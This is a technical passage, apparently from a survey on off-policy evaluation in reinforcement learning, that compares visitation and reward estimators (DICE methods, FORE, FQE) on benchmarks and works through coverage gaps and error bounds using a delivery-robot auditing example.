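Two methods can agree because they share an error, so an auditor would want to know how accurate each has been in tests where the right answer was known. Researchers have run many such tests, but most compare the reward a method predicts for the candidate policy with the reward the policy actually earns. Only a few compare predicted visitation with true visitation, and the method that does best on one kind of test may not do best on the other.

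### Visitation error and reward error

Researchers usually test predicted reward because it is easy to check. They run the new policy in a simulator a thousand times or more and average its reward. It is much harder to find out how often the policy actually visits each state. A walking robot with 20 joints hardly ever returns to exactly the same posture, so nobody can count its visits to each one. Researchers therefore test visitation estimates on processes that are small or simple enough to solve exactly.

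If an estimated occupancy $\hat d$ replaces the true one, the average of a reward $g$ is wrong by

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl[\hat d(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]\,g(s,a).$$

Errors in visitation cancel in this sum when they only move time between situations with the same reward. Suppose an estimate gets the delivery robot's total time in the corridor right, but puts 20 percentage points too much of it at the near end and 20 too little at the far end. A step takes 10 seconds at either end, so the predicted average time per step is still right. But an auditor who used the estimate to assess a blind corner at the far end would greatly underestimate how much time the robot spends there.

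Visitation errors also matter less when the reward hardly varies. If a step took 4 seconds on the floor and 4.4 in the corridor, the estimate from the uncorrected log would be 4.08 seconds per step for the candidate, and the true average would be 4.25. The estimate would be only 4% too low, even though the time in the corridor is underestimated by a factor of three.

If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the sum is at most half the total absolute difference between the two occupancies. An accurate visitation estimate therefore gives accurate answers to every question of this kind, but the estimate can be inaccurate even when the answer to one such question is accurate.

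### Tests against known visitation

Zhang and colleagues tested GenDICE on PageRank, which ranks web pages by the time a random surfer would spend on them. The surfer usually follows a random link from the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page. GenDICE had to estimate each page's long-run share of the surfer's time from only a log of moves between pages. The tests used two artificial and two real networks, which had between 100 and 3,327 pages, few enough to compute the true shares exactly.

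When records were scarce, GenDICE's shares were closer to the truth than those of a model that counted transitions and solved for the long-run distribution. In the 100-page network, GenDICE was still more accurate with 20,000 records. With 10,000 records, the logarithm of its KL divergence from the truth averaged −4.74 over 20 runs, or a divergence of about 0.009. A typical page's share is then wrong by about 13% of its own size, and the total share of any group of pages is wrong by at most 6.6 percentage points. Counting 10,000 independent visits by the surfer would leave a divergence of about 0.005. This is a good result, but the log also came from a random surfer on the same network, so the test shows how well GenDICE works with limited data and gives little evidence about how well it handles a change of policy.

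In a test published with the variational power method, the distribution in the log is further from the true one. The task is to estimate how often a single-server queue has each possible length, using records of single steps. In the default setting, the queue is empty 56% of the time in the long run, but only about 6% of the records start from an empty queue because the log samples 18 queue lengths equally often. The correction ratio for an empty queue is therefore about 10. Although the default log has only 100 records, the method usually came closer to the true distribution than a simulation based on counted transitions.

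Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage over counting to having fewer unknowns, since a network of 100 pages has 100 shares but 10,000 transition probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because a ratio with one free number per page gives the same shares as counting if it balances the logged flows exactly. The gain probably comes from stopping the fit before it balances exactly, or from how the method treats pages with few records. An auditor with a small state space might get much of this benefit by smoothing the counts.

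Fujimoto and colleagues used small neural networks to compare three methods' estimates with the exact ratios in a random walk over five states. When the input features distinguished the states well, SR-DICE learned faster than DualDICE and GradientDICE and ended with a much smaller error. When the input had only three features, too few to represent five states exactly, DualDICE eventually became more accurate than SR-DICE. The two actions were equally common in the log and under the candidate policy, so the correct ratios were all close to one, and the remaining errors must have come mostly from training.

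#### A test where the two rankings disagree

van der Laan and Kallus measured both kinds of error in the same experiment. The state and the action are single numbers. The log's state-action pairs follow a normal distribution, and so does the candidate's occupancy, which gives the true correction ratio an exact formula. FORE, minimax weight learning and DualDICE all fitted ratios from the same three-parameter class, which contains the true ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus chose critic settings that favored the two critic-based methods, and repeated the experiment on 300 logs at each of five sizes, from 500 to 10,000 transitions.

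FORE had the smallest squared error in the ratio at every size, but its reward predictions were not the best. The candidate's true value is 1.30. With 10,000 transitions, the typical errors in its predicted value were as follows.

| Method | What it fits | Typical error | Relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | Value function | 0.025 | 2% |
| FQE weighted by FORE's ratio | Ratio, then value function | 0.052 | 4% |
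| Minimax weight learning | Ratio | 0.319 | 25% |
| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 | 33% |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 | 42% |
| Ordinary FQE | Value function | 41,800 | – |

Minimax Q-function learning, the counterpart of minimax weight learning, fits a value function and uses a critic to check it. Ordinary FQE diverged here, multiplying the error by 1.22 each round. It also diverged in van der Laan and Kallus's seven-state example.

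The exact ratio would have predicted reward even less accurately than the three fitted ones. The experiment's constants, which correspond to a discount of 0.95, imply a typical error of about 0.8 when 10,000 records are weighted by the true ratio, because a few records with large weights dominate the average. A fitted ratio partly compensates for accidental imbalances in its own log, but the true ratio does not. Judging these methods by predicted reward alone would therefore have ranked a perfect visitation estimate below DualDICE.

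This also means that a large reward error doesn't prove that the ratio is bad. The results support using a value-based method, alone or combined with the ratio, to answer a single question about a reward. FORE estimated the ratio itself most accurately, but on a two-dimensional problem with a function class that contained the right answer, which auditors can rarely count on.

### Tests against known reward

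*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small graphs with runs of a few steps to a driving game with images as states and runs of 1,000 steps. The study estimated each candidate's true reward from 10,000 runs, then counted the conditions in which each method's error was within 10% of the lowest.

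The most successful method, MAGIC combined with FQE, did so 30.0% of the time. MAGIC blends a value estimate with importance-weighted corrections. FQE alone reached 23.7%, and the best pure importance-sampling method reached 4.7%. The study's only marginalized estimator, the 2018 kernel method of Liu and colleagues, reached 19.0%. It was competitive on long runs in small state spaces but often fell behind when the states were images, because it is hard to choose a good measure of similarity between images. Voloshin and colleagues left DualDICE and its relatives for later work.

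These percentages measure how close each method came to the best method, whose own estimates may be far from the truth. The environments were also favorable because the logging policy sometimes took each action that the candidate policy might take.

#### DOPE

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark called DOPE. Its tasks mostly involve simulated robots with continuous actions, and each task has between 10 and 96 policies to evaluate. The methods tested included the variational power method and one DICE method, BestDICE. No method received the logging policy's action probabilities, so those that needed them had to estimate them.

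DOPE has two sets of tasks. The nine tasks in the first set have between 5 and 67 state variables, and their logs contain between 40,000 and 3 million transitions. The logs include successful and unsuccessful runs from throughout the training of earlier policies, and the candidates learned from these same logs, so coverage is good. In the second set, some logs come from human operators, and others come from random actions or a single expert policy. Most of the candidates in this set learned by interacting with the simulator, so they are more likely to visit situations that are rare or absent in the logs.

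On the first set, FQE and learned models clearly outperformed BestDICE, the variational power method and importance sampling at predicting reward, picking the best policy and ranking all the policies. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on the first set and 0.25 on the second, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. If predicted and true rewards are roughly normally distributed, a method with a correlation of 0.69 puts two random policies in the right order about 75% of the time. At 0.25 this falls to about 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

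There were several exceptions to the general pattern:

- Importance sampling was among the best methods for making a simulated humanoid run, the task with the most state variables in the first set.
- On the second set, one version of FQE had the lowest error and was best at picking a policy, but importance sampling ranked the policies better. So did a doubly robust method, which combines importance weights with a value function.
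- When a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, no method predicted reward well. Only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

The value-based methods and the models also failed differently. On tasks where FQE did poorly, it greatly overestimated bad policies, while a model that did poorly gave all the policies similar values. Overestimating bad policies is more dangerous for an auditor, since it could get one approved.

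Fu and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the DICE and power methods performed poorly, since both had done well elsewhere. They suggest two reasons. Earlier tests typically collected data with a noisy version of the candidate policy, and in their experience all methods work better under that condition. FQE and learned models may also benefit from years of work on network designs and training methods for similar tasks, on which researchers had used these two approaches far more often than importance sampling.

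#### SR-DICE on simulated robots and Atari games

The SR-DICE experiments help separate these two explanations, because their logging policies were noisy versions of the candidate. Working with simulated robots, Fujimoto and colleagues made the candidate by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a trained policy. In their easy setting, the logging policy was the same trained policy with noise of 0.133, and the log had 500,000 transitions. In the hard setting, the noise was 0.2, the logging policy acted at random 20% of the time, and the log had only 50,000 transitions.

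SR-DICE predicted reward more accurately than DualDICE and GradientDICE on almost every robot in the easy setting. The exception was a humanoid with 376 state variables, on which GradientDICE did about as well. In the hard setting, SR-DICE did better than both, but a value-based method similar to FQE had the lowest error on every robot. So the older DICE methods did worse even when the logging policy was a noisy version of the candidate. The second explanation seems to account for more of the gap, especially since SR-DICE narrowed it with standard deep reinforcement learning training methods.

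On Atari games, the log had a million transitions, and the logging policy differed from the candidate only by taking a random action 10% of the time. Like DualDICE, GradientDICE diverged. The other methods gave stable but biased estimates. On most games, the logging policy's average reward, with no correction, was the most accurate prediction of the candidate's reward. This baseline was often the most accurate in the easy robot setting too.

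One reason is that the two policies earned similar rewards, which left little to correct, and each method's error was larger than the difference. The two policies may still have visited different states. The delivery robot's rewards would also look similar with steps of 4 and 4.4 seconds, even though its visitation changes dramatically. Readers can judge an estimator from a reward test only if they know how well the uncorrected log would have done.

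#### A thousand rewards instead of one

Fujimoto and colleagues also examined the ratios themselves in these large problems. Because the correct ratio must work for any reward, they generated 1,000 reward functions from randomly initialized neural networks and tested each set of ratios on all of them. They computed the true averages from 100 runs of the candidate. SR-DICE was the most accurate of the three ratio methods for more than 80% of the reward functions, and for more than 98% on the humanoid.

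Testing an estimate on 1,000 reward functions from random networks gives much better evidence about visitation than testing it on one, because errors that cancel for one function are unlikely to cancel for all of them. But a random network tends to spread its rewards over many states, and is unlikely to produce a reward that is 1 in one rare and dangerous situation and 0 elsewhere. An estimate could therefore do well on all 1,000 functions and still greatly underestimate how much time the candidate policy spends in that situation. Any such test should also include rewards for the specific situations that concern the auditor.

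#### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 compare marginalized estimators newer than DOPE. Che and colleagues found AVG-DICE at least as accurate as earlier ratio estimators on simulated robots and classic control tasks, and sometimes orders of magnitude more accurate. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because they roughly tuned AVG-DICE for these tests but ran its competitors with the settings from the original papers. They also say that SR-DICE still does worse than value-based deep learning methods.

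The other is the two-dimensional experiment of van der Laan and Kallus, in which the two best reward predictions used a value function. One of these two methods needed FORE's ratio, because the same regression diverged without it. Ratios may therefore be most useful for reward prediction when they support a value-based method. Neither study repeats DOPE's comparison with the newer methods, so they don't show whether its ranking would still hold. They also give no reason to think that reweighting alone now predicts reward better than value-based methods do.

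### Accuracy by state dimension, horizon and distance between policies

With a few thousand distinct states or fewer, an auditor can reasonably hope to estimate a share of time to within a few percentage points, provided the log has many records from the states that matter. The PageRank results are in this range, as is the theoretical error of 1.6 points for the delivery robot with 10,000 records. With one or two continuous variables, estimates of the ratio can also be accurate if the function class suits it.

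None of the tests above compares estimated visitation with the exact answer in a problem with dozens of state variables. For problems of that size, the only evidence is reward errors and Fujimoto and colleagues' random rewards. An auditor of such a system will therefore have to measure the error, for example on a simulated version of the task. Where possible, reducing the state to the few variables that the transitions and the auditor's concerns depend on also helps. A larger function class is not a substitute, because Voloshin and colleagues found that classes that are too flexible overfit, while those that are too simple can't represent the answer.

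How the error changes with the horizon depends partly on whether it is measured in total or per step. Van der Laan and Kallus varied the discount from 0.5 to 0.999 with 5,000 transitions, and the error in total discounted reward from their ratio methods grew roughly in proportion to the average length of a run. The error in average reward per step, which is the total error divided by that length, therefore stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging for estimating shares of time, but the experiment started all runs from the candidate policy's long-run distribution, so the true occupancy was the same at every discount. A real candidate usually starts somewhere else and takes time to settle, and the estimate has to capture how its occupancy changes during that time.

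Voloshin and colleagues found that every class of method was less accurate on long runs, especially those that use importance weights. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in experiments that DualDICE performs poorly when the discount is close to one, while GenDICE remained stable even with no discount. For long horizons, an auditor should avoid DualDICE and expect to need more data with any method.

The distance between the logging policy and the candidate probably matters most, because a method that is reliable for small changes can fail on large ones without any obvious sign. Zhang and colleagues varied this distance on several control tasks, and every method improved as it shrank. They also tried GenDICE with four learning rates, which set the size of each training step. All four gave good results with the closer of two logging policies, but only the larger rates gave reasonable results with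 the more distant one, and at one of these the estimates varied widely between runs.

The researchers could see which learning rates worked because they knew the true reward. An auditor won't know it, and would have four different estimates with no direct way to choose between them. If reasonable settings give corridor shares of 30%, 45% and 60%, the auditor should treat that range as the minimum uncertainty, since all the settings may share the same error. The settings will agree more often when the candidate is a slightly modified version of the old policy. The uncorrected log may then predict reward well too, so the auditor should report its figures next to the corrected ones to show how much difference the correction makes.

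## What happens when the log misses states the policy will reach

The more the candidate policy differs from the logging policy, the more time it spends in situations that the log records rarely or not at all. If a state-action pair is rare in the log, the correction ratio is large, and the auditor has to estimate it from a few records. If the logging policy could never have produced the pair, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero, so the ratio doesn't exist, and a longer log from the same policy wouldn't help.

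### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines as the largest correction ratio,

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

For the robot, the coefficient is 15.26, the ratio for the short route in the corridor. It is infinite if the candidate reaches any pair that the log can't contain. Older theory required a finite bound for every possible policy, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as demanding a highly exploratory dataset. An auditor with one candidate needs only that candidate's coefficient to be finite.

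The largest ratio can be misleading, because it may belong to a pair where the candidate spends almost no time. An average is often more informative. In the error bounds of *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), a root-mean-square ratio can replace the largest one. The mean squared ratio also determines the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

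which is roughly the number of direct observations of the candidate that the reweighted log is worth. The mean squared ratio for the robot is 10.33, so 10,000 logged transitions are worth about 970. Consecutive records from one run resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

If the old controller took the short route in only one of every 1,000 corridor steps, the ratio for that pair would be about 3,400, and 10,000 logged records would be about as informative as five from the new policy. A log of that size would contain on average around two short-route records from the corridor, though about one log in six would contain none. When present, these records would account for most of the total weight.

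If a log has no records showing what the candidate does in the corridor, the only records that match the candidate's choices are short-route records from the floor. These all get the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 1,640. Losing the only two matching corridor records therefore makes the diagnostic look far better. Effective sample size can reveal thin coverage but not absent coverage, because it is an average over the records that exist.

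An auditor can't prove from the log alone that coverage is absent. If the log contains 1,800 corridor steps and none of them used the short route, the auditor can be 95% confident that the old controller chose it there less than about once in 600 steps. Determining whether the controller could ever have chosen it requires knowing how the controller worked. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses the same method whether a choice was rare or impossible. It marks out a region where the data are adequate, estimates the contribution from inside that region, and only bounds the contribution from outside it.

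### How standard estimators hide the gap

Suppose the old controller had a rule against taking the short route in the corridor, and nothing else about the robot changed. The candidate still always takes the short route, so its true corridor share is still 61.6%. The log now has no data on what happens after the candidate's first step in the corridor, but standard methods still return an estimate.

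| Method | Treatment of the missing pair | Corridor share |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio estimate, after dropping long-route records | Ignores it | 0% |
| FQE with a single value for the whole corridor | Treats the short route there like the long one | 38.1% |
| Counting with action ratios, rescaled at each step | Treats the short route there like the short route on the floor | 45.0% |

Dropping the long-route records fixed FORE's problem with zero ratios in the original example. Here it leaves only floor records, and because the weights must average one, the estimate puts all of the candidate's time on the floor.

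Counting with action ratios fails less obviously. Every logged step in the corridor used the long route, so its action ratio is zero, and any probability that enters the corridor disappears at the next step. Rescaling the shares to add up to one spreads the missing probability over the remaining states. The corridor's share is 50% at every step after the first, so the process appears to have settled. The result, 45%, depends only on the steps logged on the floor.

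FQE doesn't rescale anything, but it will apply the long route's results to the short one if its function gives the corridor the same value regardless of the route. A critic-based fit has the same problem if its critics depend only on the state. It also gives 38.1%, and leaves no flow violation that would reveal the error.

In all three cases the shares add up to 100%, so nothing seems to be missing. The auditor can look for the gap by pairing each recorded next state with the action the candidate would choose there, then checking whether the log contains that pair. A fifth of the transitions in this log end in the corridor, where the candidate would take the short route, and none of those pairs has a match. With continuous states, hardly any pair matches exactly, so the auditor has to decide how similar two pairs must be to count as a match.

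### What the log can still establish

The floor records are still good, so the auditor can follow the candidate until it first enters the corridor. It begins on the floor and has an even chance of staying there at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the share of its time before it enters is

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.1}{0.55} = 18.2\%.$$

We can trace only this 18.2% from the log. The other 81.8% comes at or after a step with no matching record. It includes any later time on the floor, because the log doesn't show how often the robot returns there.

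The corridor share is at most 81.8%. It is at least 8.2%, because every run that enters the corridor spends at least one step there, and those first steps make up a tenth of the untraced time. The auditor can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

Knowing more about the building helps. If the robot can only be on the floor or in the corridor, the floor records apply again whenever it returns, and the only unknown is the chance $p$ that the short route keeps it in the corridor. Flow balance gives

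$$c = \frac{0.45}{1.45 - 0.9p},$$

which runs from 31.0% to 81.8% as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. If the auditor is also confident that the short route is no better a way out of the corridor than the long one, $p$ is at least 0.3 and the lower end rises to 38.1%.

Some estimates stay the same. For example, the chance that a run ever enters the corridor is still 81.8%, because it depends only on the floor records.

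*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of ratio estimation across several sciences, argues that a range like this is the correct answer when data are missing, not a sign that the method is too weak. That seems right for the robot, because any value between 31.0% and 81.8% is consistent with the log. A method that reports a single number must therefore be relying on an assumption to choose it.

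### Clipped occupancy

Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, turned this idea of following the candidate only as far as the data allow into a general definition. For runs of a fixed length, their clipped occupancy moves from one step to the next by

$$\bar d_{t}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min\{\pi(a\mid s),\,C_a\,\mu(a\mid s)\}\,\min\{\bar d_{t-1}(s),\,C_s\,d^{D}_{t-1}(s)\}.$$

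This is the usual forward step, except that it caps the candidate's probability of each action at $C_a$ times the logging policy's and its time in each state at $C_s$ times the log's. It discards any excess without replacing it. The clipped occupancy therefore never exceeds the true occupancy in any state, and the two are equal if the candidate never exceeds either limit.

In the altered example, the logging policy never takes the short route in the corridor, so a run drops out after its first corridor step. With the usual discount, this definition gives the corridor the same 8.2% found above.

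Lower limits reduce the number of logged runs needed for a given accuracy, which grows with the square of the sum of $C_s C_a$ over the steps, but they also discard time that the log does cover. In the original robot log, every short route has an action ratio of 5. If the auditor sets $C_a$ to 4, the estimate loses a fifth of the remaining time at each step, and only 11% is left after ten steps.

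Huang and colleagues analyze two kinds of error separately. Fitting errors can make the estimated occupancy too high or too low, while leaving out the time the policy spends in states the log misses always makes it too low. When the two are bounded separately, each adds up over the steps. They show that bounding the combined error directly can give a bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the estimates themselves may be no worse.

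The estimator needs the logging policy's action probabilities. In large state spaces, it also relies on a known set of features from which one can build the state distribution under any policy.

### Coverage-stopped FORE

Van der Laan and Kallus adapted the idea to discounted processes in 2026, as an extension of FORE that doesn't need the logging probabilities. After each forward step, coverage-stopped FORE removes whatever lands on pairs that the log doesn't cover. The result is the time the candidate spends before it first reaches an uncovered pair. If $T$ is the step at which that happens, the retained mass is

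$$m = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

For the altered robot example $m$ is 18.2%.

#### The coverage classifier

The method has to decide which pairs count as covered, and in a continuous space no list of logged pairs can settle that. It trains a classifier $c(x)$ that is 1 for pairs to keep and 0 for pairs to reject, choosing the one that minimizes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[c(x_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[w_k(x)\,c(x')] + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[1-c(x)].$$

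The classifier's loss increases by the time flowing into each pair it keeps and by $\tau$ times the log share of each pair it rejects. It should therefore keep a pair if the pair's updated ratio would be below $\tau$. Rejecting a pair that never occurs in the log adds nothing to the loss, so the classifier should always reject it.

With $\tau = 20$ and an initial weight of one on every record, keeping the short route on the floor gives a loss of 0.82 and rejecting it gives 3.27, so we keep it. In the corridor, keeping the short route gives a loss of 0.18 and rejecting it gives 0, so we reject it. In practice, this is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples, in which the logged pairs form one class and the start pairs and next pairs form the other.

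The method then fits the ratio to the remaining inflow. If a pair occurs in the log but the classifier rejects it because its ratio is above $\tau$, the method uses $\tau$ as the target for the ratio. Unlike standard FORE, this version doesn't rescale the weights, so their average over the log estimates $m$. The auditor can read this estimate as the share of the candidate's time that can be traced through the log.

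This diagnostic depends heavily on the horizon. If a process has a 1% chance of reaching an uncovered pair at each step after the first, the log can trace 92% of the candidate's time at $\gamma = 0.9$, 50% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 9% at $\gamma = 0.999$. A low value may therefore mean that the horizon is too long rather than that the log is bad at every step. It can also come from thin coverage, because of the limit $\tau$.

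#### Bounds on the full answer

If a quantity $g$ always lies between $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$, and $V_{\text{stop}}$ is the part of its average that comes from traced time, the full average $V$ satisfies

$$V_{\text{stop}} + g_{\min}(1-m) \;\le\; V \;\le\; V_{\text{stop}} + g_{\max}(1-m).$$

Each of the robot's steps takes 4 or 10 seconds, and the formula bounds the average between 4.0 and 8.9 seconds. The true average is 7.7 seconds. The same formula bounds the corridor share between 0% and 81.8%. The lower bound is below 8.2% because the method stops just before the uncovered pair and doesn't count the step on which the robot arrives.

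Van der Laan and Kallus describe the stopped value as a conservative lower bound when rewards can't be negative. If $g$ measures time near people or some other harm, the lower bound is optimistic, so the auditor needs the upper bound.

The method estimates how much time the candidate spends in each state before it leaves the log's coverage, which van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge is different from the original question. An auditor who reports only the stopped corridor share of 0% gives no information about what the robot does in the corridor.

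#### The guarantee and the experiment

The condition on the ratio class is the same as for standard FORE, but the condition on the classifier is more demanding. The classifier has to approximate the correct keep-or-reject rule for every ratio that might come up during estimation, which resembles the completeness condition that FORE was designed to avoid. Accuracy can also improve more slowly as the log grows if many pairs have ratios near $\tau$. In one case van der Laan and Kallus work out, the error bound falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, compared with about $n^{-1/2}$ for standard FORE with a simple function class.

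The method was tested on a simulated process with eight contexts, an initial stage, and a second stage where each run stays. The candidate policy always takes the same action. The logging policy takes that action a quarter of the time in covered contexts and never in the others. The share of covered contexts ranged from none to all, the gap in coverage was in either the first or the second stage, and each setting was repeated 30 times. The comparison included standard FORE and a version that caps its weights at 20 after fitting.

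| Median error with 10,000 records | Ratio | Total mass | Average of four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-stopped FORE | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Standard FORE, clipped afterwards | 0.626 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| Standard FORE | 1.154 | 0.475 | 0.315 |

The ratio error is the total absolute difference between the estimated and correct shares of time. Coverage-stopped FORE had the smallest ratio error in every run with uncovered contexts. With full coverage, its error was 0.054, close to standard FORE's 0.050, so the added steps reduced accuracy only slightly when they weren't needed. They increased the time per fit from 21 seconds to 81.

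However, all the errors are measured against the stopped occupancy, which only coverage-stopped FORE is meant to estimate. A method whose weights must average one can't get the total right when some of the time is untraceable. In this design, its median mass error would be about 0.49 even if it did everything else perfectly, which accounts for standard FORE's 0.475. Standard FORE's ratio error of 1.154 is more than twice as large, so it also assigned time to the wrong places.

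Standard FORE sometimes failed visibly. With 2,000 records, 65 of its 300 fits had ratio errors above a million on held-out records, probably because its loss rewards a higher ratio on pairs that the candidate reaches and penalizes it only on logged pairs. An auditor can check for this by applying the fitted weights to held-out records. Clipping removes the extreme values, but the estimate still assigns time to the wrong states.

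The experiment was also fairly easy for the classifier. The contexts were distinct, the logging policy took the candidate's action either often or never, and no true ratio exceeded 4. In a log of a real robot, coverage would probably fade gradually from good to none, and the retained mass would depend more on $\tau$. Reporting the retained mass for several values of $\tau$ would show how sensitive it is to that choice.

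### When features make up for missing pairs

The range for the robot is wide because nothing connects the missing pair to the recorded ones. An assumption about structure can provide that connection. Suppose the auditor assumes that the value function for time in the corridor is a sum of three terms: a constant, an amount for being in the corridor, and an amount for taking the short route. The value of the missing pair then follows from the others:

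$$Q(\text{corridor, short}) = Q(\text{floor, short}) + Q(\text{corridor, long}) - Q(\text{floor, long}).$$

The log covers all three pairs on the right. Solving the linear equations of minimax weight learning with these features gives a single corridor share of 54.9%, rather than a range from 31% to 82%. The fitted weights are no longer shares of time. They are 100% for the short route on the floor, 54.9% for the long route in the corridor, and −54.9% for the long route on the floor.

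Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out what the log has to cover in such cases. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features, $\phi_0$ its average at the start of a run under the candidate, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_D[\phi\phi^\top]$. Let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones in the log, with the candidate choosing the next action. Their measure, feature-dynamics coverage, is

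$$C_\phi = \mu_\phi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_\phi, \qquad \mu_\phi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t B^t\phi_0.$$

The vector $\mu_\phi$ plays the part of occupancy, but it describes how the features evolve and not how the states do. What matters is how well the log's features cover this one direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a large enough log, the error in the estimated total reward is at most of order

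$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. If every pair has its own feature, $C_\phi$ is the mean squared ratio, so $n/C_\phi$ is the effective sample size defined above. In the altered example the concentrability coefficient is infinite, but $C_\phi$ is 8.2, slightly better than the 10.33 of the original log without the features.

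The definition covers several earlier ones as special cases. If the features only assign states to groups, the log has to cover the groups but not every state in them. If the feature class also satisfies completeness, $\mu_\phi$ is the candidate's true average feature vector. Without completeness, the predicted features can follow a different path from the real ones and may even grow without limit, in which case small errors in the log can have very large effects.

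A log that covers the real process well may still not be enough for an accurate estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) shows that a log of moderate size doesn't guarantee one, even when the concentrability coefficient is bounded and the function class contains the true value function. Grouping states can create a simplified process in which the candidate policy spends its time quite differently than it does in the real one.

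#### The cost of a wrong structure

The guarantee of Amortila and colleagues assumes that the true value function is linear in the features. For the robot this is almost true. The true value of the short route in the corridor is 7.53 steps, and the sum above gives 7.41 when computed with the other true values. But the estimated value at the start of a run is 5.49 steps when it should be 6.16. The misfit of 0.12 steps grows to an error of 0.68 because the candidate keeps returning to the missing pair. The estimated corridor share is 6.8 percentage points too low.

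More data from the same controller won't reduce this error. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) separates an estimate's error into sampling error, which disappears with a large enough log, and the features' own error multiplied by an approximation factor, which remains. The auditor can't detect the misfit from the log either, because three features fit the three recorded pairs exactly and only the missing fourth pair could reveal it. With more recorded pairs than features, poor predictions on held-out records would suggest a misfit, but good predictions would show only that the structure holds where the log has data.

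An auditor who relies on features should therefore also report the range obtained without them. The 54.9% estimate is a guess within that range unless there is reason to think that the route has about the same effect in the corridor as on the floor.

### What an auditor can do about a gap

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing records, and a few well-chosen ones can be more useful than a much longer log. If a supervised robot takes the short route in the corridor 100 times, the auditor can estimate the chance of staying there with a typical error of 0.04. If the auditor already knows the floor's transitions well, this narrows the range for the corridor share from 31–82% to about six percentage points either side of the estimate.

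For larger problems, Huang and colleagues give a procedure that builds coverage one step at a time. It estimates where each policy in a given set would be at the next step, chooses a few policies whose mixture covers all the others, and uses that mixture to collect the next batch of data. With $d$ features, $d$ policies are enough to keep every state ratio at or below $d$, apart from estimation error. The procedure requires permission to run exploratory policies, which may be hard to get if the old controller avoided an action because it was dangerous.

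It may be easier to change the candidate. Suppose the new controller takes the short route on the floor but keeps the old rule in the corridor. The altered log then covers everything the controller does. The controller's corridor share is 38.1%, its largest ratio is 3.8, and 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 3,200. Unlike a stopped estimate, this estimate covers the full behavior of a policy that someone could deploy, although the restricted controller may lose some of the original candidate's benefit. In a continuous space, the controller would also need to reliably detect at run time when it is about to leave the log's coverage, so that it can switch to the old rule.

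If neither remedy is possible, the auditor should give the range rather than a single figure. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reporting interval estimates when coverage is poor and not deploying until more data are available. Sometimes the range is enough to reject a candidate. If the site allows the robot to spend at most 25% of its time in the corridor, this candidate fails, because even the lowest value consistent with the log is 31%. If the limit is 70%, the log can't show whether the candidate meets it.

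## Error bars, validation and the deployment decision

If the log covers everything the candidate will do, the auditor gets a single figure for the corridor, 61.6% in the original example, and has to decide how far to trust it. An error bar helps only partly with that decision, because it shows how much the estimate would vary from one log to another and can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

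### Combining a ratio with a value function

An auditor who has fitted both a ratio $\hat w$ and a value function $\hat Q$ for the same quantity $g$ can use each to correct the other. The doubly robust estimator does this by putting both into the Lagrangian of Yang and colleagues:

$$\hat V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\hat Q(s_0,a_0)] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(s_i,a_i)\bigl[g(s_i,a_i)+\gamma\hat Q(s_i',a_i')-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr].$$

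The first term is the usual value-based estimate. The second is a weighted average of the Bellman residuals of $\hat Q$ over the log. If $\hat Q$ is right, the residuals average zero and the weights don't matter. If $\hat w$ is right, flow balance makes every term in $\hat Q$ cancel and leaves the weighted average of $g$. Subtracting that case from the general one gives the error in a large log:

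$$\hat V - V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(\hat w(s,a)-w(s,a))\,\delta(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $w$ is the true ratio and $\delta$ is the average residual of $\hat Q$ at each pair. The error is therefore a product of the two functions' errors.

The simulator that used a 0.7 chance of the robot staying in the corridor on the short route, instead of 0.8, has a value function with an average residual of 0.110 for the short route in the corridor and zero for the short route on the floor. A ratio that corrects only for actions underestimates the share of time spent in the corridor by 41.4 points, so the combined estimate is too low by 0.414 × 0.110, or 4.5 points.

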